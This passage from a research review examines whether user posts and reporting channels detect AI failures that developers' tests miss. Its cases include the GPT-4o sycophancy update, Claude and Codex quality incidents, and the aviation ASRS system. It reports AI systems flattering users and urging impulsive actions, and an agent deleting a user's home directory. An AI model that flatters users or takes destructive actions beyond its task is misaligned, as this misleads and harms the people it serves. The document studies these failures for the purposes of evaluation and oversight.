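The researchers also compared their categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert list of 24 kinds of risk. The Reddit categories fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three, including AI welfare and the concentration of power. They also contained more specific problems that the expert list lacked, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

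This comparison shows that Reddit users worry about many of the same things as experts, but not whether their posts are accurate or early. The model's training data probably included published lists of AI risks, so some of the overlap may come from the model instead of the posts. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how much of the result depends on the model would require comparing different models and instructions.

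The model labeled 45% of posts as user frustration, 16% as hallucinations and other inaccuracies, and 14% as psychological distress. User frustration often accompanied a more serious label, but many of the posts were complaints that a company could handle through ordinary product improvements.

### What people wrote about work

The posts closest to practitioner reports came from people describing AI at work. The share of posts classed under misleading claims about AI's abilities grew over the 18 months. Many of these writers said that executives who didn't understand AI's limits had ordered them to use it and left them to make it work without support. Others complained of having to "comb through" poor AI output from colleagues.

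Such posts are good evidence that some employees feel this way, but weaker evidence that AI made their teams less productive. Even experienced programmers in METR's trial misjudged how AI affected their speed. Posts about specific events are easier to check. One writer described watching a junior colleague paste more than 200 customer records into a chatbot while fixing a database query. Another described returning to find that an AI agent had deleted a home directory. An investigator could ask for a log in either case.

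Gig workers wrote the most posts in the category on bias and unfairness. Delivery drivers and people paid to label data described the software that set their pay as "deceptive" and "manipulative". They know what they earned, but they can't see how it was calculated or what others were offered. The forged post about a food delivery company's "desperation score" would have fitted this category, and counting posts would not have revealed that it was fake.

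The model didn't record the writer's occupation, so the dataset can't separate a nurse's account from a patient's. The way Rowe and colleagues chose subreddits also disadvantages professional forums. Suppose a nursing forum had 10,000 posts in two months, 100 of them about AI harm, while a chatbot forum had 100 posts, 30 of them about AI harm. The chatbot forum would rank far higher because 30% of its posts were about harm, compared with 1% for the nursing forum, even though it had fewer such posts.

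Rowe and colleagues drew their first examples from 90 subreddits, including ones for cybersecurity, artists and data labellers, but none for medicine, nursing or teaching. The two legal subreddits are for members of the public seeking advice. The researchers suggest running their method on specialised forums, which would cost only about $600 for a million posts. Establishing who the writers are would be harder, but researchers could perhaps invite those who describe their experiences in detail to identify themselves privately.

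### From months to days?

Rowe and colleagues conclude that their method "compresses harm-detection timelines from months to days". Their best evidence is a set of 8,500 posts about losing an AI companion. The posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Smaller peaks followed changes at Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters. Posts increased within days of each of these events.

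The companies chose the dates of these changes, so they knew them in advance. OpenAI also brought GPT-4o back after the August complaints, so it had evidently heard them without the new method. The researchers ran their analysis in August 2026, a year after the largest peak. They showed that the posts appeared within days, but not that an analyst at the time would have picked them out from everything else that was rising.

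The analysis also benefits from hindsight. The researchers selected their 1,000 subreddits by the share of harm posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the period. This favored forums that had filled with complaints by then over forums whose problems had faded, so some of the growth in harm posts may come from the selection. They also chose three trends to describe in detail and did not count how often posts in a subcategory rose without a real change behind them.

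Elsewhere in the paper, Rowe and colleagues more cautiously call the method a scouting tool and leave for future work whether users' anxieties reliably predict real harm. Until that is answered, no one can say that the method detects harms in days.

### Three years of r/ChatGPT

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an early warning. It analysed 137,154 posts from that subreddit, dated December 2022 to November 2025. Software sorted the posts into topics without a preset list, and a language model labelled them. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment to an AI companion rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025.

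Both trends turned upward at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, according to the researchers' statistical model. But the statistical model could place a turning point only at one of twelve product releases, so it would link any change to a release. The result is still informative because the turning point could have fallen at any of the other eleven, but it can't rule out a cause between releases.

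The researchers then simulated live monitoring by feeding in the posts in date order. The method raised an alert when the share of posts on a topic was clearly more than 5% above its earlier level. It used sequential tests, like those in the study of vaccine reports, to keep the chance of a false alert below 10%. The earliest alert about therapy came on 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o extremely flattering.

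The result is promising, but the researchers already knew which topic had turned out to matter. They note that an alert about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have come at a similar time, and it isn't clear that anyone would have considered it important. The date also depended on how the software defined the topics. With the definitions it had learned by March 2023, the method never raised an alert about therapy.

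OpenAI was also aware of the issue. It had discussed users' emotional reliance on GPT-4o in the model's safety document in August 2024, more than two months before the simulated alert. The posts added evidence that this kind of use was growing.

Growing use also doesn't necessarily mean growing harm. Among posts that were about therapy but not companionship, 20% contained a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. An alert in October 2024 would not have shown that some people were becoming delusional, but it could have given a regulator a reason to ask OpenAI for usage data, or psychiatrists a reason to ask patients about chatbots, about ten months before Keith Sakata's post.

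### The missing test

WEB-RADR's researchers decided in advance what would count as success, so their results could show that the project had failed. Neither of the AI studies had a comparable list of harms.

| | WEB-RADR | Ten FDA signals | Reddit harm study | r/ChatGPT study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 4.3 million and 2.0 million | 935,246 | 5.7 million | 137,154 |
| Known harms to find | 200 and 62 | 10 | None | None; one trend chosen in hindsight |
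| False links as controls | Yes | 6 | None | None |
| Compared with | VigiBase | Reports to the FDA | An expert list of risks | News and OpenAI's statements |

A proper test for AI would start with a list of harms later confirmed by other means, such as a court ruling, a developer's admission or a controlled study, with the date of each confirmation. Each entry should name both a product and a harm, such as a particular coding assistant and deleted files, because nobody can tell what to fix from a rise in posts about "hallucinations". The list would also need plausible suspicions that investigators had examined and rejected.

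The researchers would choose the forums, the language model's instructions and the alert rule using only information from before the test period. The model would also need to have been trained before that period, since later training data might include evidence of which fears came true. The researchers would feed in the posts in date order, then publish the share of real harms flagged early, the lead time and the number of false alarms, with the same figures for another source such as the AI Incident Database.

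If a method flagged 20 of 60 confirmed harms early, its sensitivity would be 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 46%. That would be enough to show that it did better than Twitter and Facebook, whose sensitivity was at most 16% in WEB-RADR's larger set. False alarms matter just as much. An analyst who checked all 47 Reddit subcategories every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each check, would get about 120 false alarms a year.

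### Who posts and what spreads

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so a search will probably miss harms that mainly affect older people or those who don't write in English. In the drug studies, people posting about atorvastatin on another site were on average 54 years old, ten years younger than the patients in FDA reports. Analysts could correct for these skews only if they knew each writer's age and background.

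Prolific writers were less of a problem on r/ChatGPT than in the California AI scribe's comment box. The posts came from 89,346 people. Most posted once, and only 32 posted more than 50 times. But the posts are a selective sample, because people who post only once have usually found something they think is worth telling strangers.

That judgement changes as a product becomes familiar. Posts about programming made up a shrinking share of r/ChatGPT, probably because coding with ChatGPT was no longer news or because programmers had moved to specialised forums. By contrast, OpenAI classified about 2% of ChatGPT messages as emotional or companionable, but such uses were involved in at least 30% of the complaints that Dai, Garcia and colleagues identified in the week after GPT-5's release. A subject's share of posts can therefore be many times its share of use. The gap may partly reflect how much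 the subject matters to people, but it can't be converted into a rate of harm.

Dai, Raji and colleagues argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) that social media mainly reveals problems that are "amenable to virality". Posts about ChatGPT's flattery spread easily because the flattery affected nearly everyone and produced funny or shocking screenshots. The California doctors complained that their scribe left out instructions for changing a dose gradually. That omission could hurt a patient, but few people outside medicine would share a post about it.

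Some methods give popular posts extra weight. Dai, Garcia and colleagues let votes and comments influence which topics their software learned, reasoning that widely discussed posts mattered more to the community. This weighting is sensible for studying a community, but a search for rare failures would need to weight a post with no votes as heavily as one with thousands.

### Posts written by machines

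AI systems now write some of the posts that researchers search for evidence about AI. On r/ChatGPT, a topic made up of long, poetic passages that appeared to be AI-generated grew from 1.0% of posts in January 2023 to 6.8% in April 2025. Many users were openly sharing what ChatGPT had told them, and such posts can be useful evidence of how the chatbot behaves. Deleting all machine-written text would discard that evidence, and might also remove a true account that a nurse had used AI to tidy up.

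Coordinated campaigns are a greater danger. The 8,500 posts about lost AI companions average about 110 a week, so someone who added another 110 could double the count in an average week. The University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on one forum within a few months, which suggests that a campaign of this size would be easy to run. A company could invent complaints about a rival's product, or hide genuine complaints about its own among many positive posts.

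An analyst who sees a sudden rise in posts can take a random sample of 50 and count how many contain a first-hand account of a specific event. If ten do, the analyst can ask those ten people for logs, dates and the name of the product. Two detailed replies from unconnected people would be better evidence of a real fault than the other 48 posts.

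## Failures that users noticed and tests missed

Asking users for logs is worth the trouble only if they sometimes know about a fault that the developer doesn't. Supporters of reporting say they do, and their argument has four premises:

1. Formal evaluations sample situations that the developer anticipated.
2. People also use AI systems in other situations, and some failures occur there.
3. Users notice some of these failures.
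4. Their reports reach someone who can fix the problem.

Three well-documented cases support the conclusion that users can find what tests miss, but each of them strains at least one premise.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

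OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update, which covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No test required for launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

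Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although their concern was more about tone and style than sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

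The testers' unease was an almost pure example of an expert anecdote, and it was the best warning OpenAI had before launch. But nobody outside the company knows how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. If testers had disliked the feel of all five, their unease about this one would have been very weak evidence of a problem.

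OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but nobody had turned that work into a test that an update had to pass.

The case also shows that users can miss faults. The people in the A/B test liked the faulty version. OpenAI's early assessment was that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the model more agreeable. A flattered user has little reason to complain, and may need to see other people's conversations to realise that the chatbot praises everyone.

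### Claude in August and September 2025

The Decoder reported that by late August 2025, programmers on Reddit, X and YouTube were sharing examples of broken or contradictory code from Anthropic's Claude models. They were right that something had gone wrong, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

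Starting on August 5, one fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of the model's requests. Starting on August 25, a wrong setting on another group of servers corrupted some answers from three models. A faulty compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip, affected the smaller Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

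On September 9 Anthropic announced that it had fixed two bugs, and thanked users for "detailed community reports" that helped isolate them. It closed the incident on September 17, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). The routing fault had lasted about a month.

In a postmortem quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the finished program doesn't penalize mistakes the model corrects along the way, but a programmer has to wait while it corrects them. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly if users had not submitted them as feedback. A user's report could therefore give engineers access to the evidence as well as alert them to the problem.

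The programmers could run into these faults while using Claude in ordinary ways. The same request could succeed or fail depending on which server handled it, so even a test of every imaginable request could have missed the faults if it ran on a healthy server. To cover this case, the second premise has to include unexpected conditions inside the developer's own systems as well as unexpected uses.

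### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Six months later, programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become forgetful and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product.

| Change | Began | Ended | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | March 4 | April 7 | Shorter waits | Less intelligent answers |
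| Deletion of old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | March 26 | April 10 | Faster restarts | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude lost track of why it was doing things |
| A 25-word limit on text between actions such as file edits | April 16 | April 20 | Less wordy output | Poorer code |

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. For example, if a hypothetical fault affected 1% of sessions, and users were ten times as likely to complain about those sessions as about others, total complaints would rise by 9%. If the company normally received 100 complaints a day, chance alone would move the daily number by about 10 either way, enough to hide the rise on any single day. Over a month, the fault would add 270 complaints, against chance variation of about 55, but 9% growth in the number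 of users could produce the same increase.

Neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the faults at first. Many employees were using a different version of Claude Code from the public one. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause once they were looking for it.

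The word limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. Drops of that size are easy to miss. Suppose a model passes 80% of coding tasks and a change reduces this to 77%. If each version attempts 200 different tasks, chance alone typically moves the gap between them by about four percentage points. A tester would need roughly 2,900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, or fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks.

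Outside developers also measured the decline. Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 actions. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing it immediately, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that these symptoms closely match the confirmed causes, although Anthropic's account does not verify all her claims.

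Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, disputed one of her explanations. A February change had hidden the model's reasoning from the screen, but Cherny said it did not reduce the reasoning itself. The change did remove reasoning from the transcripts on users' computers, which probably affected her figures. He also named two changes that could have reduced the depth of reasoning: the lower default effort and a February 9 change that let the model adjust the length of its reasoning.

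Laurenzo's analysis estimated that reasoning had dropped about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic later blamed. The February 9 change could explain part of that drop, or the drop could be an artefact of the missing text. Her logs are much better evidence than a complaint that Claude "feels" worse, but an outsider who didn't know what the developer had stopped saving could misread even 6,852 files.

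The last premise of the argument is that complaints reach people who can act. These complaints did, but Anthropic acted slowly and left the lower effort setting in place for 34 days. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open about the problems. Its own account credits the fixes to people who used the program's feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples online".

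OpenAI withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter users after only a few days. One reason it acted faster than Anthropic may be that its update reached all ChatGPT users at once, while each of Anthropic's changes affected a different group at a different time.

### Right about the decline, wrong about the cause

In both Claude cases, many users believed that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power or had swapped in a weaker model. The company denied it. In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. In its 2026 account, it traced the decline to changes in Claude Code, not in the underlying models.

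These denials are less credible than the admissions, because a company gains nothing by inventing faults in its own product but has good reason to deny rationing. Nolan notes that the speculation continued after the 2026 account, while Anthropic was having outages and limiting use at peak hours. Still, the three documented changes explain the main symptoms, and nobody has produced comparable evidence of secret rationing.

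People who said that Anthropic had turned something down to save time and money were partly right. The company deliberately lowered the default effort, and bcherny described the new setting as a "sweet spot on the intelligence-latency/cost curve". Users saw a notice about the change in the program.

Suspicions about hidden models also have some basis. InfoQ reported that Reddit users had noticed Claude Code passing some subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model, which was visible only in detailed logs. When Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's apps sent some prompts on sensitive subjects to the older Opus 4.8 instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer. These practices don't show that a secret swap caused the earlier declines, but they do show why users can't rule one out from the answers alone.

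Anyone assessing a report should judge the symptom and the explanation separately. A programmer can see that an agent has stopped reading files before editing them, but not which setting changed on the server. The same applies to clinicians' reports of delusions linked to chatbots.

### Complaint waves with no clear fault

Companies write postmortems about faults they have found, but seldom about complaints that did not lead them to a fault. Readers of postmortems will therefore tend to overestimate how often complaining users are right.

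In August 2024, users said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become less helpful. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic replied that it had changed neither the model nor the system that runs it, and that an initial investigation had found no widespread problem. The complaints may have been wrong, since people give a model harder tasks and notice more of its mistakes as its novelty wears off. But Anthropic's evaluations did not at first detect the 2025 faults, so the initial finding in 2024 is only moderate evidence that nothing was wrong.

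OpenAI investigated a similar wave of complaints more thoroughly. They were about Codex, its coding agent, and grew around the launch of a new model on September 15, 2025. The company moved all its employees to the public version, removed more than 60 internal switches and examined over 100 user reports a day. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, concluded that no single large fault explained a steady decline, but the team did find smaller ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and repeated summarising of long conversations made answers less accurate. A bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People had also begun to use Codex with more complicated sets of tools, which could make it perform worse even if the model had not changed.

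The investigation missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer with the username johnzfitch, describes a security feature that had been in Codex since October 1, 2025. It removed settings that some programs need to find fast mathematical software, so those programs used a slower version without warning. In the developer's benchmark, one calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it. OpenAI merged a fix on January 9, 2026, the day after the developer reported the cause, and thanked them in the release notes.

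This fault affected only certain computer setups and can't explain complaints made before October. The wave of complaints therefore doesn't confirm that Codex declined. Some users had real but different problems, which were grouped under a general claim that Codex was getting worse.

A weak measurement can also make a complaint look better supported than it is. In April 2026, a widely shared post claimed that a benchmark had "proved" a decline in Claude Opus 4.6, citing a drop in accuracy from 83.3% to 68.3%. BeInCrypto reported that the computer scientist Paul Calcraft replied that the earlier test had used six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks common to both, the scores were 87.6% and 85.4%. In a six-task test, one extra failure lowers accuracy by almost 17 points, which is more than the 15-point drop in the post. The post's conclusion was still partly true, because Claude Code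 was performing worse during that period.

A few specific reports can be more useful than a large number of general complaints. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026) that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. The deletions mostly happened when users had given Codex full access to their computers without safeguards. The model tried to set up a temporary folder, made a mistake and deleted the user's home directory instead. A few reports were enough to establish this because each described a definite event on a particular machine.

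### People and automated monitors

After release, users and engineers also catch failures that automated monitoring misses. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that humans reported 38.3% of incidents in these services and 13.7% in a comparison group from other cloud services. They examined hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024.

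The 38.3% includes failures found by Microsoft's own engineers as well as by customers, and the monitors were not formal evaluations. One monitor, for example, raised an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of failures that users found and tests missed. It is also a share of recorded incidents, which exclude failures that nobody noticed.

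These monitors are good at detecting a slow or unavailable service, which was the main symptom in about half of the serious incidents. In another 14.5%, the service ran normally but its output was wrong or unsuitable, and users often had to report it. Monitoring was also immature, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Humans may report a smaller share of incidents now that companies have had time to build better monitors.

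The same study offers some evidence that human reports are accurate. Of the incidents that humans reported, 6.6% were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those that monitors raised. But these reports had already become entries in Microsoft's incident system, so they are not comparable with raw complaints on a forum. Human reports were harder to act on. Engineers passed 14.3% of them to a different team, compared with about 9% of the automated alarms, and the human reports took longer to resolve. Automated alarms often included the name of the failing service and a link to a repair guide.

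### Would better tests have caught them?

A critic could say that these cases show poor testing rather than the value of user reports. The companies' remedies support this objection. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. Anthropic's broader evaluations revealed the damage from the word limit. Anthropic also had AI models review the code change behind the deletion bug. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

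But users had already shown the companies where to look. Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug reached users. Better testing would have left fewer failures for users to find, but the next fault may be somewhere else.

Experiments that test people and chatbots together are better than larger benchmarks at catching these failures. In the hidden-rule experiment, an agreeable chatbot raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. OpenAI could have run a similar experiment on its April update. Its A/B test involved people, but it recorded whether they liked the answers, not whether the answers misled them.

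Such experiments can also find failures that users don't notice and so can't report. Physicians often missed the errors researchers had planted in AI-drafted replies, and the programmers in METR's trial did not notice that AI had slowed them down. Reports from either group would have been falsely reassuring, but the researchers could check people's impressions against a known answer.

These studies are too slow and too small to replace reports. Anthropic made its three damaging changes to Claude Code within six weeks, and could hardly have run a trial like METR's for each. A laboratory session of an hour or two also can't reproduce a conversation that lasts for months.

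### What users seldom report

Reports have blind spots of their own, and adding more users does not remove them.

| Failure | Why few people report it | What could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | The output looks complete unless the user remembers what is missing | Comparison with a recording or full record |
| Delayed harm | The user may no longer connect it with the AI | A study that follows users for months or years |
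| Statistical discrimination | Each person sees only one decision | A comparison of outcomes between groups |
| Rare catastrophes | The first report may come after the disaster | Deliberate attempts to provoke the failure |

Discrimination is particularly hard for an individual to see. Suppose an AI hiring tool accepts 30% of applicants from one group and 24% of equally qualified applicants from another. The tool rejects most people in both groups, and none of them can tell whether it would have accepted them as a member of the other group. An auditor sending matched applications would need about 850 from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

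Sidhu and colleagues argue that developers may entirely miss some harms with diffuse effects, so detecting them depends on reports from the people affected. That is plausible if each person can recognise the harm, as someone who has become dependent on a chatbot might. But a job applicant who has no way of knowing that anything went wrong can't report it.

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random test of 10,000 conversations has a 0.1% chance of producing it, while users of a popular chatbot will probably encounter it every week. Users are therefore much better placed to discover rare but minor faults. But it would be reckless to wait for users to encounter catastrophic failures, such as a chatbot helping with a biological weapon, so testers have to search for those on purpose.

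The third premise, that users notice failures, also weakens as people hand more of their work to AI. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious to someone working directly with Claude Code, but that in automated work it can stay "silent until 3 tasks downstream". By then, whoever finds the mistake may not know which step caused it.

### Estimating what both sources miss

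Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then catching a second batch and counting how many have marks. The same method, called capture-recapture, can in principle estimate how many kinds of AI failure remain undiscovered, with tests as one catch and user reports as the other.

Suppose tests find 40 types of failure in a product, users report 25, and 10 types appear on both lists. Users have reported 10 of the 40 types that tests found, or a quarter. If they have also reported a quarter of all the types that exist, their 25 reports imply a total of 100:

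total = (found by tests × reported by users) / found by both = (40 × 25) / 10 = 100

The two lists together contain 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 types, so both sources have missed about 45.

Even in ideal conditions, the estimate is rough because it depends on an overlap of only 10. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 130 types, which would leave between about 5 and 75 undiscovered. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same type. If an analyst misses two of the ten matches, the overlap drops to eight and the estimate rises to 125.

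The Claude Code case shows that complaints can be difficult to match to their causes. The deletion bug made the agent forgetful, and Anthropic believes it also used up customers' usage limits faster than expected. A list based on symptoms would count this one bug as two failures. Any of the three changes could also have prompted a complaint that "Claude has got worse".

The calculation also assumes that the sources are independent, so that a failure found by tests is no more or less likely than any other to appear in users' reports. In practice, both tend to find whatever is obvious. Suppose a product really has 300 types of failure, 60 of them obvious and 240 subtle. Tests find 30 of the obvious types and 10 of the subtle ones. Users report 20 obvious types and five subtle ones. Within the obvious group, chance alone would give an overlap of 10, and within the subtle group almost none:

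(30 × 20) / 60 = 10

(10 × 5) / 240 ≈ 0.2

An analyst would again see lists of 40 and 25 with an overlap of about 10, and estimate a total of 100. But the true total is 300, so both sources have missed 245 types instead of 45, and the analyst could not detect the error from the counts alone.

Developers can cause the opposite error by fixing what their tests find. In the example of the product with 100 types of failure, the developer might repair 20 of the 40 types that tests found before release, including five that users would otherwise have reported. Users would then report 20 types, five of which tests had also found, and the estimate would be (40 × 20) / 5 = 160. If the developer repaired everything its tests found, there would be no overlap and the formula would divide by zero.

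User reports can also influence later tests, as they did when OpenAI began testing for sycophancy. If the developer in the example adds tests for five of the types that only users had found, the test list grows to 45 and the overlap to 15. The estimate falls to (45 × 25) / 15 = 75, although the product still has 100 types of failure. To avoid this, an analyst should use the test results from before any complaints arrived.

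No adjustment to the estimate can account for failures that neither source could find. The estimate may therefore miss discrimination that nobody has noticed and a catastrophe that nobody has yet triggered. The GPT-4o and Claude cases can't supply the missing numbers either, because they became well known for being failures that users found and tests missed.

A developer could improve the estimate by recording the date and source of every failure before testers and users learn what the other group has found. With a third source, such as experts who read a random sample of conversations, analysts could check whether tests and user reports overlap more than chance would predict. A hospital whose doctors already review AI-drafted notes could provide such a sample more easily than a chatbot company whose engineers may not read most conversations.

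## Reporting channels built for practitioners

A hospital that wants to learn from its doctors' experience of an AI scribe needs a reporting channel with a standard form, a body that receives the reports and a procedure for reviewing them. Suppose a doctor complains online that her scribe "got a dose wrong again". On a form, she would give the product, the date, what the note said and what she had prescribed. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposes similar fields for AI incident reports, including the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data and the people affected.

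A form may not record whether the patient took the wrong dose, so a reviewer may have to phone the doctor to ask. A pharmacist who reads the report may notice that two drugs have similar names, and an office that pools reports from twenty hospitals may find that four other doctors have seen the same mix-up. The doctor is more likely to report a wrong dose that she signed off herself if she is protected from punishment. But patients benefit only if someone who can change the AI scribe, or stop using it, is required to respond.

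### Fifty years of pilots' reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning the pilots of other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains.

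In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, people in aviation were still uneasy about giving such sensitive information to the agency that could punish them, so the FAA asked NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and has since received over 2.3 million reports.

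Anyone can send a report. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 (53%) of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026. Other civil aviation pilots sent 1,418, flight attendants 1,302, air traffic controllers 266 and mechanics 260.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can tell a routine complaint from a serious hazard. They combine reports about the same event into one record, and may phone a reporter if something is unclear. NASA then removes identifying details, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, and destroys the original.

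If a report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can fix it, but NASA has no power to order a fix. One alert concerned two charts that showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and gave a date for correcting it. NASA issued 36 alerts in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports it received that month.

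Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who breaks a rule escapes a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, accident or sign that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

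The FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it from another source. It can't ask NASA who sent a report or use the report to punish anyone. But NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached, so the protection is strongest when nobody was hurt. If lawmakers copied it for medicine, it would help a doctor who caught a scribe's error in time. It would not help a doctor whose patient took the wrong dose, even though that doctor has much more to fear from reporting.

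### Why two million reports give no rate

The FAA advises against using ASRS reports to work out trends or how common different problems are, even though the number of flights is well known. Many events go unreported, and some groups are more motivated to report than others. Some people file mainly to reduce their own blame, so pilots may report a mistake that could lose them their licence more often than an equally dangerous one that broke no rule. AI usually lacks a comparable count of uses, but better data on chatbot use would not correct for uneven reporting.

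Reporters can also be wrong about what happened. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not verify reports. Confidentiality makes later verification harder, because nobody can ask the reporter another question once NASA has returned the name strip.

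According to FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports enter the public database. Analysts choose which ones need detailed study, so a count of database entries partly reflects their judgment.

Under-reporting is worse in some fields than in others, however. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. The median reporting rate for drug reactions was 6% in the studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed. A bird strike is probably harder to overlook or to blame on something else, and people in several jobs may notice the same one. At least ten systems besides the main one also supplied reports. Reporting rates for different AI failures could vary just as widely.

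### Who should run a channel for AI

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which people affected by a particular AI system report their own experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to evaluate the system and acts on certain results, for instance by withdrawing an update or warning staff.

Most existing schemes lack at least one of these. The AI Incident Database covers every AI system, so its entries are seldom enough to evaluate any one product. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau collects individual complaints about financial companies and sends each one to the company, which must reply. Researchers have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted. A hospital that corrected every faulty note but never reviewed the errors together would have the same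 weakness.

The choice of administrator affects both what the channel can find and what can follow from it.

| Administrator | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | Knows when the system changed and can repair it | Can narrow the scope, or ignore and hide the findings |
| Deploying organisation | A hospital, for a scribe it bought | Can change how staff use the tool and press the vendor | Cannot repair the tool itself |
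| Outside body | A regulator or charity | Can apply legal or public pressure | Knows little beyond the reports |

Reporting projects run by outside organizations have had mixed results. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation had volunteers report YouTube videos they regretted watching, and found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. FairFare, which collects ride-hailing drivers' pay records, influenced legislation. But such projects often depend on grants, and UberCheats, a similar tool for drivers, no longer exists.

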